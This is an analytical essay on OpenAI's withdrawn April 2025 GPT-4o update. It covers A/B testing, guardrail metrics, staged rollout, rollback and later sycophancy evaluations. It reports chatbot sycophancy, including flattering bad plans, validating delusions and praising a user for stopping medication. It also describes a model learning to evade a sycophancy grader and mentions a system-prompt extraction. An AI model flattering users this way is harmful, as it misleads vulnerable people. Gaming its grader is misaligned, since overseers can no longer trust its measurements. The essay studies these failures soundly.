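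False beliefs can be just as durable. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude's users had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Some lost money or became isolated, yet most kept their beliefs, and some thanked Claude. If Anthropic had surveyed these users three months later, many might still have given Claude the highest rating.

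A late survey inside ChatGPT would reach only people who still use it, so it would miss those who left in disgust and those who became too ill to continue. To reach them, OpenAI would have to contact everyone who had been in the test.

There is a strong argument that a company shouldn't overrule adults who are still happy with a product after months of use, provided they know what they are getting. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone else is not necessarily harmful, since patients rely on doctors all the time, and they allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If a user enjoys compliments and takes them as such, his satisfaction is a reasonable guide. It is a weaker guide if he mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion on his marriage, because his satisfaction then depends on a false belief about what he received.

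Asking users about their lives would be more informative than asking them about ChatGPT. A company could ask whether a quarrel ended, whether a plan worked, how often users see friends and whether they wish the chatbot had been more critical. Phang and colleagues similarly measured loneliness, socializing and dependence. If OpenAI had randomly assigned people to HH or GG for a month and compared the groups on such measures, any clear difference would have come from the model rather than from existing differences between heavy and light users.

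Such a study is slow and imperfect. It relies on people's own reports, and Phang and colleagues warn that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes to appear. They also believe users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and opt in, which limits the test to volunteers. Four of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. A live test of a chatbot's new personality comes close to an experiment on users' emotional well-being, even if the company records only thumbs, choices and return visits.

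## Rules for weighing a live test against other evidence

OpenAI launched HH in April 2025 because users liked it, although some of its expert testers had misgivings. The launch went badly, but that alone does not make the decision unreasonable, because OpenAI did not yet know what it knew a week later. Much of the software industry would have made the same choice, since companies have learned from years of A/B tests to distrust their experts.

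### Why companies trust tests over experts

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a new way of displaying ad headlines on the search engine Bing. Managers gave the idea a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer ran an A/B test of it. The new headlines raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) calls it the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history. The paper also describes a test of slightly darker text colors, which helped more users find what they were looking for. Design experts were skeptical because the difference was barely visible, so Microsoft repeated the test on 32 million users and got similar results.

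Most ideas that companies test do not improve their main measure of success. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected estimates of the success rate, which is 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search team. Rydberg (2026), in *The Real ROI of Experimentation*, gives a rate of roughly 12% for the music service Spotify. Somebody at each company thought these ideas were worth building, so experts evidently predict users' reactions poorly.

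But these figures mainly show that people overrate ideas they want to launch, whereas HH's testers were objecting to an update. Where nine ideas in ten fail, someone who objects to every idea is right nine times out of ten. The headlines and the colors are better evidence against doubters, since experts underrated both. Still, advocates of testing, one of whom ran Microsoft's experiments, picked these two successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often doubters are wrong.

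A low success rate also makes a positive test result less reliable. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 work. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. Of the other 900, 2.5%, or about 23, look significantly better by chance. About 22% of the apparent successes are therefore false, which is the figure Kohavi and colleagues give for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. They recommend repeating tests with surprising results.

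The argument for trusting tests also holds only if the metric captures what the company wants. Kohavi and Thomke write that many companies get this wrong. Bing counted the new headlines as a success because they raised revenue without hurting the main measures of user experience. OpenAI wanted a model that people would like and that would follow the Model Spec, including its rule against sycophancy. Its live test was a better guide than its experts to whether people would like HH, but it did not measure whether HH flattered them. Testers who knew the Model Spec well were the better source on flattery.

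### What the testers' objection was worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The calculation about false successes uses it, and it can also apply to the testers' objection. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a company considers 2,000 updates and 5% of them, or 100, have a serious behavioral fault such as sycophancy. Testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 60 objections to faulty updates and 190 to sound ones, so an objection raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 60/250, or 24%.

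The company then runs an A/B test, and users like the update. How this result changes the probability of a fault depends on how often users like faulty updates. The table assumes that users like half of the sound ones.

| How often users like faulty updates | Faulty updates with an objection that users like | Sound updates with an objection that users like | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
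| 50%, the same as sound ones | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 80%, because the fault is flattery | 48 | 95 | 34% |
| 10%, because the fault is broken code | 6 | 95 | 6% |

If the testers suspect that an update writes broken code, a positive A/B test is a good answer, because users would have noticed. If users cannot tell faulty updates from sound ones, the test leaves the objection exactly as strong as before. And if the fault is one that users enjoy, their approval supports the objection. The odds of a fault are then

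(5/95) × (60/10) × (80/50) ≈ 0.51

or about one to two, which is a probability of 34%. A negative test would have lowered it to 11%, although the company would then have had another reason not to launch.

These figures assume that testers and users react independently once we know whether an update is faulty. But blatant flattery may be both easier for testers to notice and more popular with users. If so, an objection from testers followed by an enthusiastic live test result would be even more worrying than the example suggests.

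The result depends heavily on the testers' record. If they object to half of all sound updates, an objection raises the probability of a fault only from 5% to 6%, and users' approval then raises it to 9%. OpenAI presumably knew how often its testers had complained about earlier updates and whether they had been right, but it has not published this. The starting figure of 5% may also be too low for April 2025, when OpenAI's leaders had already received puzzling emails from users. If 20% of updates are faulty, an objection and users' approval together raise the probability to 71%.

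An update with a 34% chance of being faulty is still more likely to be sound, so whether to launch it depends on how much harm each mistake would do. For every 48 faulty updates in this position there are 95 sound ones, so holding them all back is the better policy if launching a faulty update does more than about twice as much harm as holding back a sound one. In April 2025, holding HH back for a week would have meant another week of GG, which worked well enough that OpenAI later went back to it. Launching a sycophantic model meant giving it to 500 million people, some of whom asked ChatGPT about their medication or their marriage. I would put the harm from launching at far more than twice the harm from waiting, if the person deciding knew that sycophancy was the possible fault.

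That condition is OpenAI's best defense. A one-in-three chance of a chatbot with a slightly annoying tone is acceptable. But the defense fails if the manager knew of the Slack discussion that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. It is weak if the manager never asked what felt off, since asking would have taken almost no effort.

### Launch rules with guardrail metrics

A company can avoid arguing over each launch by deciding in advance which test results will allow it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses. The rule sorts a test's metrics into four types, and a change must meet the conditions for all four to launch.

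| Type of metric | Condition for launch | Example at Spotify |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least one is significantly better | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | The test shows that none is worse by more than a set margin | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration | None is significantly worse | Share of users whose app crashes |
| Quality | Nothing suggests that the test itself went wrong | Number of users in each arm |

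In this example, a new feature that gets people to play more music passes only if it does not take too much time away from podcasts. Spotify also checks whether any success or guardrail metric has gotten worse.

Guardrail and deterioration checks treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose OpenAI had graded 500 conversations in each arm of a test and found that 10% were sycophantic with the current model and 12% with the new one. The difference of two percentage points is only about one standard error, so it is not statistically significant, and the new model passes a deterioration check. If sycophancy is instead a guardrail metric with a margin of one point, the new model passes only if the results make an increase of more than one point unlikely. These results are compatible with an increase of up to about five points, so the model fails.

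Statisticians call the guardrail check a non-inferiority test and its margin a non-inferiority margin. If the two models were equally sycophantic, OpenAI would need about 11,000 conversations per arm, each from a different user, for the new version to have an 80% chance of passing. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* points out that a deterioration check does not increase the number of users a test needs. But in a small test, a deterioration check will often miss real harm and pass the new version, whereas a guardrail check will usually stop it. For something as serious as sycophancy, the guardrail check seems the right choice.

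### How the error rates combine

Spotify's rule requires only one success metric to improve, so each additional metric gives a useless change another chance to pass by luck. If OpenAI treated thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits as three independent success metrics and allowed each a 5% chance of a false success, a useless update would have a 14% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Dividing the 5% by the number of success metrics corrects for this by allowing each about 1.7%.

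A change must pass every guardrail metric, so a harmful change gets no extra chances to pass, and the 5% significance threshold needs no adjustment. But a harmless change can fail any of them by chance. If each check has 80% power, a harmless change passes five independent checks 33% of the time and ten only 11% of the time.

Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the accepted risk of wrongly stopping a good change by the number of guardrail metrics plus one. The extra one accounts for the success metrics, which also have to produce a result. With ten guardrail metrics and an overall risk of 20%, each check may wrongly stop a good change only 1.8% of the time. By the usual formula, a test then needs about 2.3 times as many users as it would for a single check with 80% power. (Deterioration and quality checks require a further adjustment, which is usually small.)

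The researchers simulated tests of a change that was better and did no harm, using five success metrics and five guardrail metrics, all independent. The change passed Spotify's full rule 26% of the time without any corrections and 86% of the time with them. A company that adds guardrail metrics without adding users will therefore reject many good updates, and its managers may learn to ignore the rule.

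### What Spotify's rule would have meant for HH

Users reportedly preferred HH and were more likely to return daily, and there is no public evidence that any metric got worse or that the test was invalid. OpenAI had no guardrail metric for sycophancy, so HH would almost certainly have qualified for launch under Spotify's rule alone.

The rule does not take the testers' objection into account. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that, in their experience, decision makers always use some information from outside the test. They recommend moving as much of it as possible into the test, and warn that experimenters often leave out a guardrail metric because it would need too many users. If experimenters still consider that metric when they decide, they lose control of the risk of a mistake. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a plainer account of the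 same rule, adds that the rule does not suit decisions that partly depend on factors a test cannot model.

The rule might also have helped OpenAI by requiring someone to write down beforehand what must not get worse. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) advises defining guardrail metrics before a test, because people who have already seen the results will find a way to explain away any harm. A team looking through the Model Spec for guardrail metrics would have come across sycophancy, though a team that expected a "fairly subtle" update might not have looked.

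Guardrail metrics that only limit the change per update do not prevent gradual drift. If OpenAI allowed sycophancy to rise by one percentage point per update, five updates could raise it by five points even though each one passed. A fixed upper limit on sycophancy would prevent this, although OpenAI would have to justify the limit.

### Veto, trigger or one input among several

PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes an Airbnb test of a checkout page that left out the hosts' house rules. Bookings rose, but guests' review ratings, a guardrail metric, fell. At Airbnb, a group of stakeholders reviews a result like this and decides whether to continue the test. Rydberg likewise writes that guardrails "force the conversation" and should lead a team to investigate, which is looser than Spotify's published rule.

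A company can likewise treat its testers' objections as a trigger for further work. It can also give testers a veto, or consider their objections alongside all the other evidence, as OpenAI did with HH. The invented example allows a rough comparison of these three options. Of the 2,000 updates, testers objected to 143 that users liked, and 48 of these were faulty. Suppose a targeted test for the suspected fault detects 75% of faulty updates and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones.

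| What the company does about the objection | Faulty updates launched | Sound updates blocked | Sound updates delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules it because users like the update | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats it as a veto | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Runs a targeted test and follows the result | 12 | 19 | 76 |

A veto is simple and catches the most faults, but it blocks about two sound updates for every faulty one. This matters more when a company considers more updates. At five major updates a year, it would block a sound one about every four years. At fifty, it would block more than two a year.

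A veto also lets a few people stop an update because they dislike its style. The company could require them to name the rule that the update breaks. They could then block a launch because the model flatters people, which the Model Spec forbids, but not because it "feels slightly off." OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good.

With a targeted test, the company keeps most of the sound updates. If we ignore the harm from delay, this is better than a veto unless launching a faulty update does more than about six times as much harm as blocking a sound one. But the testers have to be specific enough for someone to know what to test, and the company has to have a suitable test or be able to build one quickly. In the example, 14% of the updates that pass are still faulty.

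Airbnb's guardrails flag about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stop about five of them, according to InfoQ (2021). The other 20 may have been false alarms, or the reviewers may have accepted some harm in return for a benefit. Stricter settings require longer tests, especially when a test includes few users. Airbnb can keep these tests from taking too long by allowing a larger apparent harm before anyone reviews them, but this makes the guardrail weakest in small tests like OpenAI's.

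Weighing an objection alongside other evidence is the best method in principle, because it can account for how strong each piece is. A detailed complaint from five testers should count for more than a vague one from a single tester, and user approval should count for less when the suspected fault is flattery. In practice, someone has to make these judgments shortly before a launch that many colleagues want, and compare a numerical test result with an objection that may be only a feeling. If the company always follows the test result, objections never change the decision, because an update that users dislike would not launch anyway.

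For HH, a targeted test would probably have been the best choice. GG was already in use, so a delay of a few days would have done little harm. The testers could have explained what bothered them, and OpenAI could have run even a crude sycophancy test, such as the one with business plans, on both models. If HH had done clearly worse, OpenAI would have had a test result to weigh against users' approval, rather than only a feeling.

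None of these three methods would help with a fault that testers do not notice. In the example, testers do not object to 40 of the 100 faulty updates, and users like 32 of those 40. The company can catch those 32 only by testing every update for the fault or by noticing it after the release.

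## Rollout, detection and rollback

Some OpenAI staff had misgivings about HH before its release, but the company acted on the model's sycophancy only after the model had reached nearly every ChatGPT user. OpenAI finished the rollout before it started monitoring the results.

### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI gives most of this timeline in its post of 2 May.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
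|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release HH |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed ChatGPT's system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Started a full rollback to GG |
| Tuesday 29 April | Completed the rollback for free users, then for paying ones |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Altman wrote on X that day that the personality had become too sycophantic and promised fixes, "some today and some this week" (quoted in Fortune). On Monday the teams that work on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters. Nick Turley recalled thinking, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly."

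### The change to the system prompt

The system prompt, or system message, holds the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, out of the user's sight.

OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, but a user known as elder_plinius extracted it from the model before and after the change. Simon Willison compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). OpenAI had replaced instructions to adapt to the user's preferences and "match the user's vibe" with instructions to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

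OpenAI could make this change in one evening because it didn't have to change the model itself. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which are set during training and held in memory on the company's servers. To change the prompt, OpenAI only had to edit a few sentences that it sends to those servers. To go back to GG, it had to load a different set of numbers onto them while hundreds of millions of people kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it took about 24 hours to do this in order to keep the service stable.

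In a later update to his comparison, Willison notes that OpenAI had ruled out the old line about the user's vibe as the cause, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt long before HH. The line had looked like an obvious cause, especially since Aidan McLaughlin had blamed the launch system message and announced an "antidote". The new prompt could help even if the old one hadn't caused the flattery, because an instruction not to flatter can suppress a habit that comes from training.

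OpenAI says the new prompt removed "much of the negative impact" but has published no measurements. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Fortune that such a change may only hide a model's sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford also told the magazine that a full remedy would require changes to how developers build and train models. The prompt was a sensible stopgap for a day or two, since HH was still answering people's questions while OpenAI prepared the rollback.

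### How the public found the problem

The public rollout reached far more users than the live test. If one user in 100,000 found HH's flattery bad enough to post about it, a test arm of 50,000 users would produce 0.5 posts on average, with a 61% chance of none. A rollout to 500 million users would produce 5,000 posts.

People also read the replies, and anyone who saw a screenshot on Reddit could judge the wording. OpenAI's A/B test reduced the replies to totals of thumbs, choices and visits, in which a thumbs-up for a good recipe counts the same as a thumbs-up for a dangerous compliment.

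Once users suspected a fault, they tried to provoke it. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that one user claimed to have saved a toaster at the expense of some animals. In Willison's favorite example, ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius, and the Reddit user who posted the exchange wrote that it had recommended investing $30,000. The user also shared the prompt, so others could try it. Professional red teamers do something similar, but here thousands of people could do it at once and build on each other's successes.

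Some faults took a long conversation to find. Georgetown Law quotes a user who talked to GPT-4o for an hour before it began "insisting that I am a divine messenger from God". A tester who spent only ten minutes on each topic would have missed this.

Finally, the public knew that something had changed. OpenAI made no formal announcement because it expected the update to be subtle, but Altman had posted about it on Friday. People in the live test had also used the older version the week before, so they could in principle have noticed the difference, but companies do not usually tell A/B test participants that they have a new version. ChatGPT's answers also vary between conversations, so a participant who suddenly got a lavish compliment had little reason to suspect a new model, and no large group of other users to compare experiences with.

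The public was much slower with GG. Futurism's *Tone Shift* reports weeks of complaints before Altman's Sunday post, so they began before HH. According to NDTV, one user told Altman that ChatGPT had felt "very yes-man-like lately", and he replied, "Yeah it glazes too much" ("glaze" is slang for "flatter"). eWeek traces the problem to GG, the update of 27 March. GG had thus been the default for about four weeks, with hundreds of millions of users and steady complaints, and OpenAI had not withdrawn it. A full release is therefore not a reliable test for sycophancy either, perhaps because people notice a sudden jump in flattery more readily than a high but familiar level of it.

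### What the complaints could establish

People who post about ChatGPT are not a random sample of its users, and neither are people who click thumbs up or thumbs down. If 1% of 500 million users disliked HH and one in 1,000 of them posted a complaint, that would produce the 5,000 posts in the example, even with 99% of users content. The outcry therefore does not prove that the A/B test was wrong about what most users preferred.

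Vocal users do not always object to flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many protested until it came back. Simply following the loudest complaints would have led OpenAI to withdraw a sycophantic model in April and restore one in August.

The screenshots in complaints about HH were good evidence that the model had a fault, regardless of how many people were angry. If ChatGPT really praised someone for stopping their medication, it broke the Model Spec, whatever share of its users approved. OpenAI's staff could check a screenshot by giving HH the same prompt several times, which would expose most fakes. They would still need a proper sample of conversations to find out how common the fault was.

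### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, checks the results, and expands to a larger share only if the results are acceptable. Microsoft's engineers call one form of this controlled rollout, in which each step is also an A/B test. The users who still have the old version serve as the comparison group.

OpenAI released HH over two days, so it may have done so in steps. But it reports no pause between steps, and its two days of monitoring came after the last one. By then it no longer had a comparison group, unless it kept some users on GG without mentioning it. Without one, it would have had to compare a weekend of HH with earlier days of GG, and people may well ask a chatbot different things on a Sunday than on a Wednesday. OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping a holdout group of, say, 1% of users on GG for a few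 more weeks.

How long to wait at each step of a rollout depends on the fault. A bug that crashes the app shows up within minutes, while the public took about two days to notice HH's flattery. Emotional dependence may take weeks to develop, so a weekend test on 5% of users would reveal little about it.

The company should also write down its stopping rules before the rollout starts. OpenAI could have decided to stop if complaints about flattery were clearly more common with HH, or if its staff could reproduce a reply that encouraged someone to stop taking medication. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. With five independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good update has a 23% chance of setting off at least one. That is tolerable when a false alarm leads only to a few days of investigation.

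Suppose OpenAI had released HH to 1% of its 500 million weekly users on Thursday, then to 5% from Friday through Sunday. At most about 25 million people would have used it, instead of up to 500 million. Both real numbers would be lower, because not every weekly user opens ChatGPT on a given weekend.

The next table shows what OpenAI might have seen at each step. It uses invented rates of complaints about flattery, one in 100,000 HH users and one in 250,000 GG users. The last column uses the earlier example, also invented, of a new model raising the weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania from the 0.07% baseline to 0.084%.

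| Users with HH | Complaints about HH | Complaints from equally many GG users | Additional people with signs of psychosis or mania per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (a test arm) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 5 million (1%) | 50 | 20 | 700 |
| 25 million (5%) | 250 | 100 | 3,500 |
| 500 million (100%) | 5,000 | no GG users left | 70,000 |

HH would already stand out at 1%, because the gap between the two groups is 30 complaints and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight. But OpenAI can make this comparison only if it knows which version each complainer had. It can tell from a report sent inside ChatGPT, which is tied to an account, but usually not from a post on X.

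A public outcry is less likely at this scale because it depends on people copying each other. Suppose that, after a full release, each post leads two more people to bait ChatGPT and post the result. The first 5,000 posts lead to 10,000 more, then 20,000, and so on until people lose interest. If only 5% of users have HH, each post leads to an average of 0.1 more, and the original 250 posts grow to about 280. Everyone else who tries the prompt gets GG's milder answer and may conclude the screenshot is fake.

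In a staged rollout, complaints would probably still have surfaced, but as a few hundred reports that OpenAI had to look for. It might have missed them among the complaints about GG if it did not sort reports by version. If it had judged each step only by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits, HH would presumably have passed every step and gone out to everyone a week or two later.

A staged rollout also has drawbacks. The company has to run two models side by side, and most users wait longer for any real improvement. In return, it can undo a mistake more easily, because most of its servers are still running the old model. For HH, the delay would have done very little harm, and holding the release at 5% would have spared up to 475 million people.

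### What the rollback restored

OpenAI describes the model it restored only as an earlier version of GPT-4o with "more balanced" responses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as the November 2024 version, but the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal both identify it as the March 2025 version. The March date is much more likely, since the Times got it from interviews inside the company, along with the version's name, GG.

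GG was more balanced than HH, but it still seems to have been sycophantic. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covers GG too, and the Journal's report in Mint describes the model as still sycophantic after the rollback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding.

GG's gains helped far more people than the few whom flattery put at risk, and an older version might have had other faults. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it could not measure how much flattery it was accepting in exchange for better math. It had scores for comparing the versions on coding but judged sycophancy mostly by impression, an imbalance that had also allowed HH to be released.

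HH was the default for about four days. GPT-4o then remained the default until August, first as GG and then with any later updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT acted as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer, so HH can account for only a small part of this behavior. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Journal that GPT-4o was involved in most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had compiled. This is limited evidence because GPT-4o was the model most people used, and the figure does not separate HH from GG or earlier versions.

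### Tests by outsiders after the rollback

Journalists and researchers soon tried the restored model. A CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god (CNN, 2025). It suggested some metaphorical senses in which she might be, then said there was no evidence that she was literally a god. The answer is reassuring, but the test was very easy. The reporter asked a direct question with an obvious right answer, whereas the user whom ChatGPT called a divine messenger had been talking to it for an hour.

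Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, made a more serious attempt. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* examines what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the release, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. According to Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory*, the subtitle describes the results as "extremely weird" and includes the line "We're a long way from making AI behave." Such results suggest that the rollback may not have fully fixed the problem, but they do not by themselves establish that GG flattered people as much as HH.

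Outsiders also have trouble testing the product people use. In mid-2025 Anthropic evaluated GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models through the API, which lets programmers send prompts directly to a model. It warned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can add instructions and safety filters that the API lacks. This caveat matters particularly for sycophancy because OpenAI's first remedy was to change the instructions in ChatGPT's system prompt. Researchers who test GPT-4o without that prompt might see more or less flattery than ChatGPT users do.

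In October 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The comparison suggests GPT-4o had room for improvement months after the rollback, but detecting mental health problems is a different skill from avoiding flattery.

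### Rollback as a safety measure

A rollback can leave users with a sycophantic model if the version it restores was already sycophantic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the version before GG gave sycophantic answers to 5% of requests for advice, GG to 10% and HH to 20%. Going back to GG removes two thirds of the total increase but still leaves twice as many sycophantic answers as the earliest version gave. Users who compare GG with HH will feel that the problem has gone away. OpenAI could have guarded against this by running the same sycophancy test on all its recent versions and using the results to choose which one to restore. The best time to run the test is before an emergency, because on a Sunday night the previous version is the only one that the company can restore quickly and with much confidence that it will run.

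Even completely replacing HH with GG did not remove HH's replies from existing conversations. ChatGPT generates each reply using the earlier messages in the conversation, so when a user continued one from the weekend, GG's input included HH's compliments. If HH's flattery had shaped what ChatGPT's memory stored about a user, that could carry over as well. Starting a new conversation leaves the old messages behind, but not necessarily the stored memories.

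The rollback also did not help people who had already acted on HH's advice. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed users that the answers they had received might have validated their doubts or urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the fault in two public posts, but neither mentions a message to the people who had asked ChatGPT about their medication or marriage that weekend.

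## Tests for sycophancy and launch checks since the rollback

The rollback returned ChatGPT's users to an older model but did not change the release process that had let HH through. On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to change that process. It said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to stop a launch, let volunteers try some versions early, give its expert testers more weight, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and tell users about changes. OpenAI has clearly become better at measuring sycophancy since then, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a bad result would stop a release.

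### Volunteers, experts and notice

OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", but there appears to be no public record of one for a default ChatGPT model. Unlike people in an A/B test, volunteers know that they have a new version and can write down what bothers them. But volunteers probably like chatbots more than most people do, so an alpha phase is better for finding faults than for estimating how many users would mind them.

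The promise to value expert testing more is difficult to check because managers weigh opinions in private. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. It has since consulted more than 80 licensed experts, according to Digital Trends, which cites a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026. These experts helped define a good answer, which is useful but different from trying a finished model and objecting to its release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a case in which its testers' misgivings outweighed good A/B test results.

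OpenAI's record on giving notice started badly. In August 2025, three months after the promise, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people deserve at least several months to switch models, because even users without delusions can form strong bonds with a model. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 but didn't publish the safety results until later that month.

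In May 2025 OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of even minor updates, and by August 2026 it was doing better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for an update to ChatGPT's everyday models, kept the promise. It came out on the day of the update and disclosed a test on which one of the new models had done worse than the old one.

### Scores on prepared prompts

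In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, includes results from two such tests. The first is an offline evaluation that uses messages that resemble real ones and could elicit flattery. Lower scores are better.

The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. The fast version's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, a large improvement, but that GPT-4o was probably still sycophantic, as the March version had been. OpenAI has not published a score for HH, which would have shown whether the test detects the fault that led OpenAI to adopt it.

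These scores come from prompts that OpenAI chose because they could elicit a bad response, so the rate in ordinary use may be far lower. The card also describes the score as reflecting the level of sycophancy, so an average of 0.145 could come from a few very flattering answers or from many slightly flattering ones. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports that sycophantic replies "dropped from 14.5% to less than 6%", which is easy to misread as a share of everything ChatGPT writes.

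The test's results depend on its grader, which in tests like this is usually another language model. For GPT-5's factual errors, OpenAI had people check the automated grader's work, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reports no such check for sycophancy. Agreement there may well be lower, because people can look up a date but may still disagree about whether praise for a business plan is excessive.

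OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This is a more thorough remedy than a new system prompt, which OpenAI concedes has less effect than post-training. But if the same or a similar grader produces both the reward and the test result, the model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader catches 90% of blatant flattery but only 20% of the subtle kind, such as leaving out an objection the user would not want to hear. Before training, a model flatters blatantly in 10 of 100 answers and subtly in another 10, and the grader flags 11. After training, it flatters blatantly in 2 and subtly in 14, and the grader flags an average of 4.6. The measured rate falls by almost 60%, but the real rate falls only from 20% to 16%. OpenAI could check whether something like this happened to GPT-5 by asking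 people who had no part in designing the reward to grade a sample of answers from both models.

Another gap concerns GPT-5's router, a program that chooses which version answers each message. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include which responses users prefer, so it might learn to send people to the more flattering version. Judging by the offline test, this could do little harm because the two main versions scored almost the same, but it would do more if they differed widely.

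### Counting sycophantic replies in live traffic

The second test in the GPT-5 card addresses the main weakness of the April A/B test, whose measures could not separate flattery from usefulness. In early A/B tests of the fast version of GPT-5, OpenAI measured the share of sycophantic replies in a random sample. The share was 69% lower than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users.

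A small test is enough for this measurement. Suppose, hypothetically, that GG flatters in 10% of its replies to requests for advice and HH in 20%. By the usual formula for 80% power, OpenAI would have to grade only about 200 such replies per arm, each from a different user, to detect the difference. If only one reply in ten gives advice and the others are never sycophantic, a random sample of all replies would need about 2,400 per arm. Either number is tiny for a company with 500 million weekly users. Even with few users, the April test could have caught HH's flattery if someone had graded the model's replies.

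OpenAI published only the relative change, so we don't know how common sycophancy still is. A 69% drop would leave 3.1% of replies sycophantic if the old rate was 10%, and 0.31% if it was 1%. The relative change is enough for a company deciding whether a model is better than the last one, but regulators and users deciding whether to trust the model's advice need the actual rate.

Anthropic has published actual rates for its chatbot, Claude. Willison quotes its finding that 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance included sycophantic behavior, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. We can't compare these figures with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted replies, and they defined sycophancy differently. But they show that a chatbot can have a low overall rate and still have high rates on a few sensitive topics.

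The live measurement also comes late, since real people have already read the replies.

### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for testing a new model on real conversations without exposing anyone to it. The researchers take a recent ChatGPT conversation and delete everything after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader model labels any misbehavior. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is out, the researchers grade a sample of its real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

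OpenAI researchers tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5 and its successors, tracking 20 kinds of misbehavior. Where the frequency of prohibited content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was correct in 7 of 13. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

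For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the model would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Many kinds of misbehavior had barely changed, so that assumption was already close to right for them. Replay was more accurate for most of the kinds that had changed a lot, which are the ones that matter for a launch decision.

Sycophancy is not among the 20 kinds. The closest is emotional reliance, for which the forecast was far too low. Replay predicted 10.6 bad replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, slightly below the 12.6 measured for GPT-5.2. After release, the researchers measured 32.1, three times the forecast. They trace most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, and expect to reduce them. Still, someone using this forecast to decide whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have expected emotional reliance to stay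 about the same, but it more than doubled.

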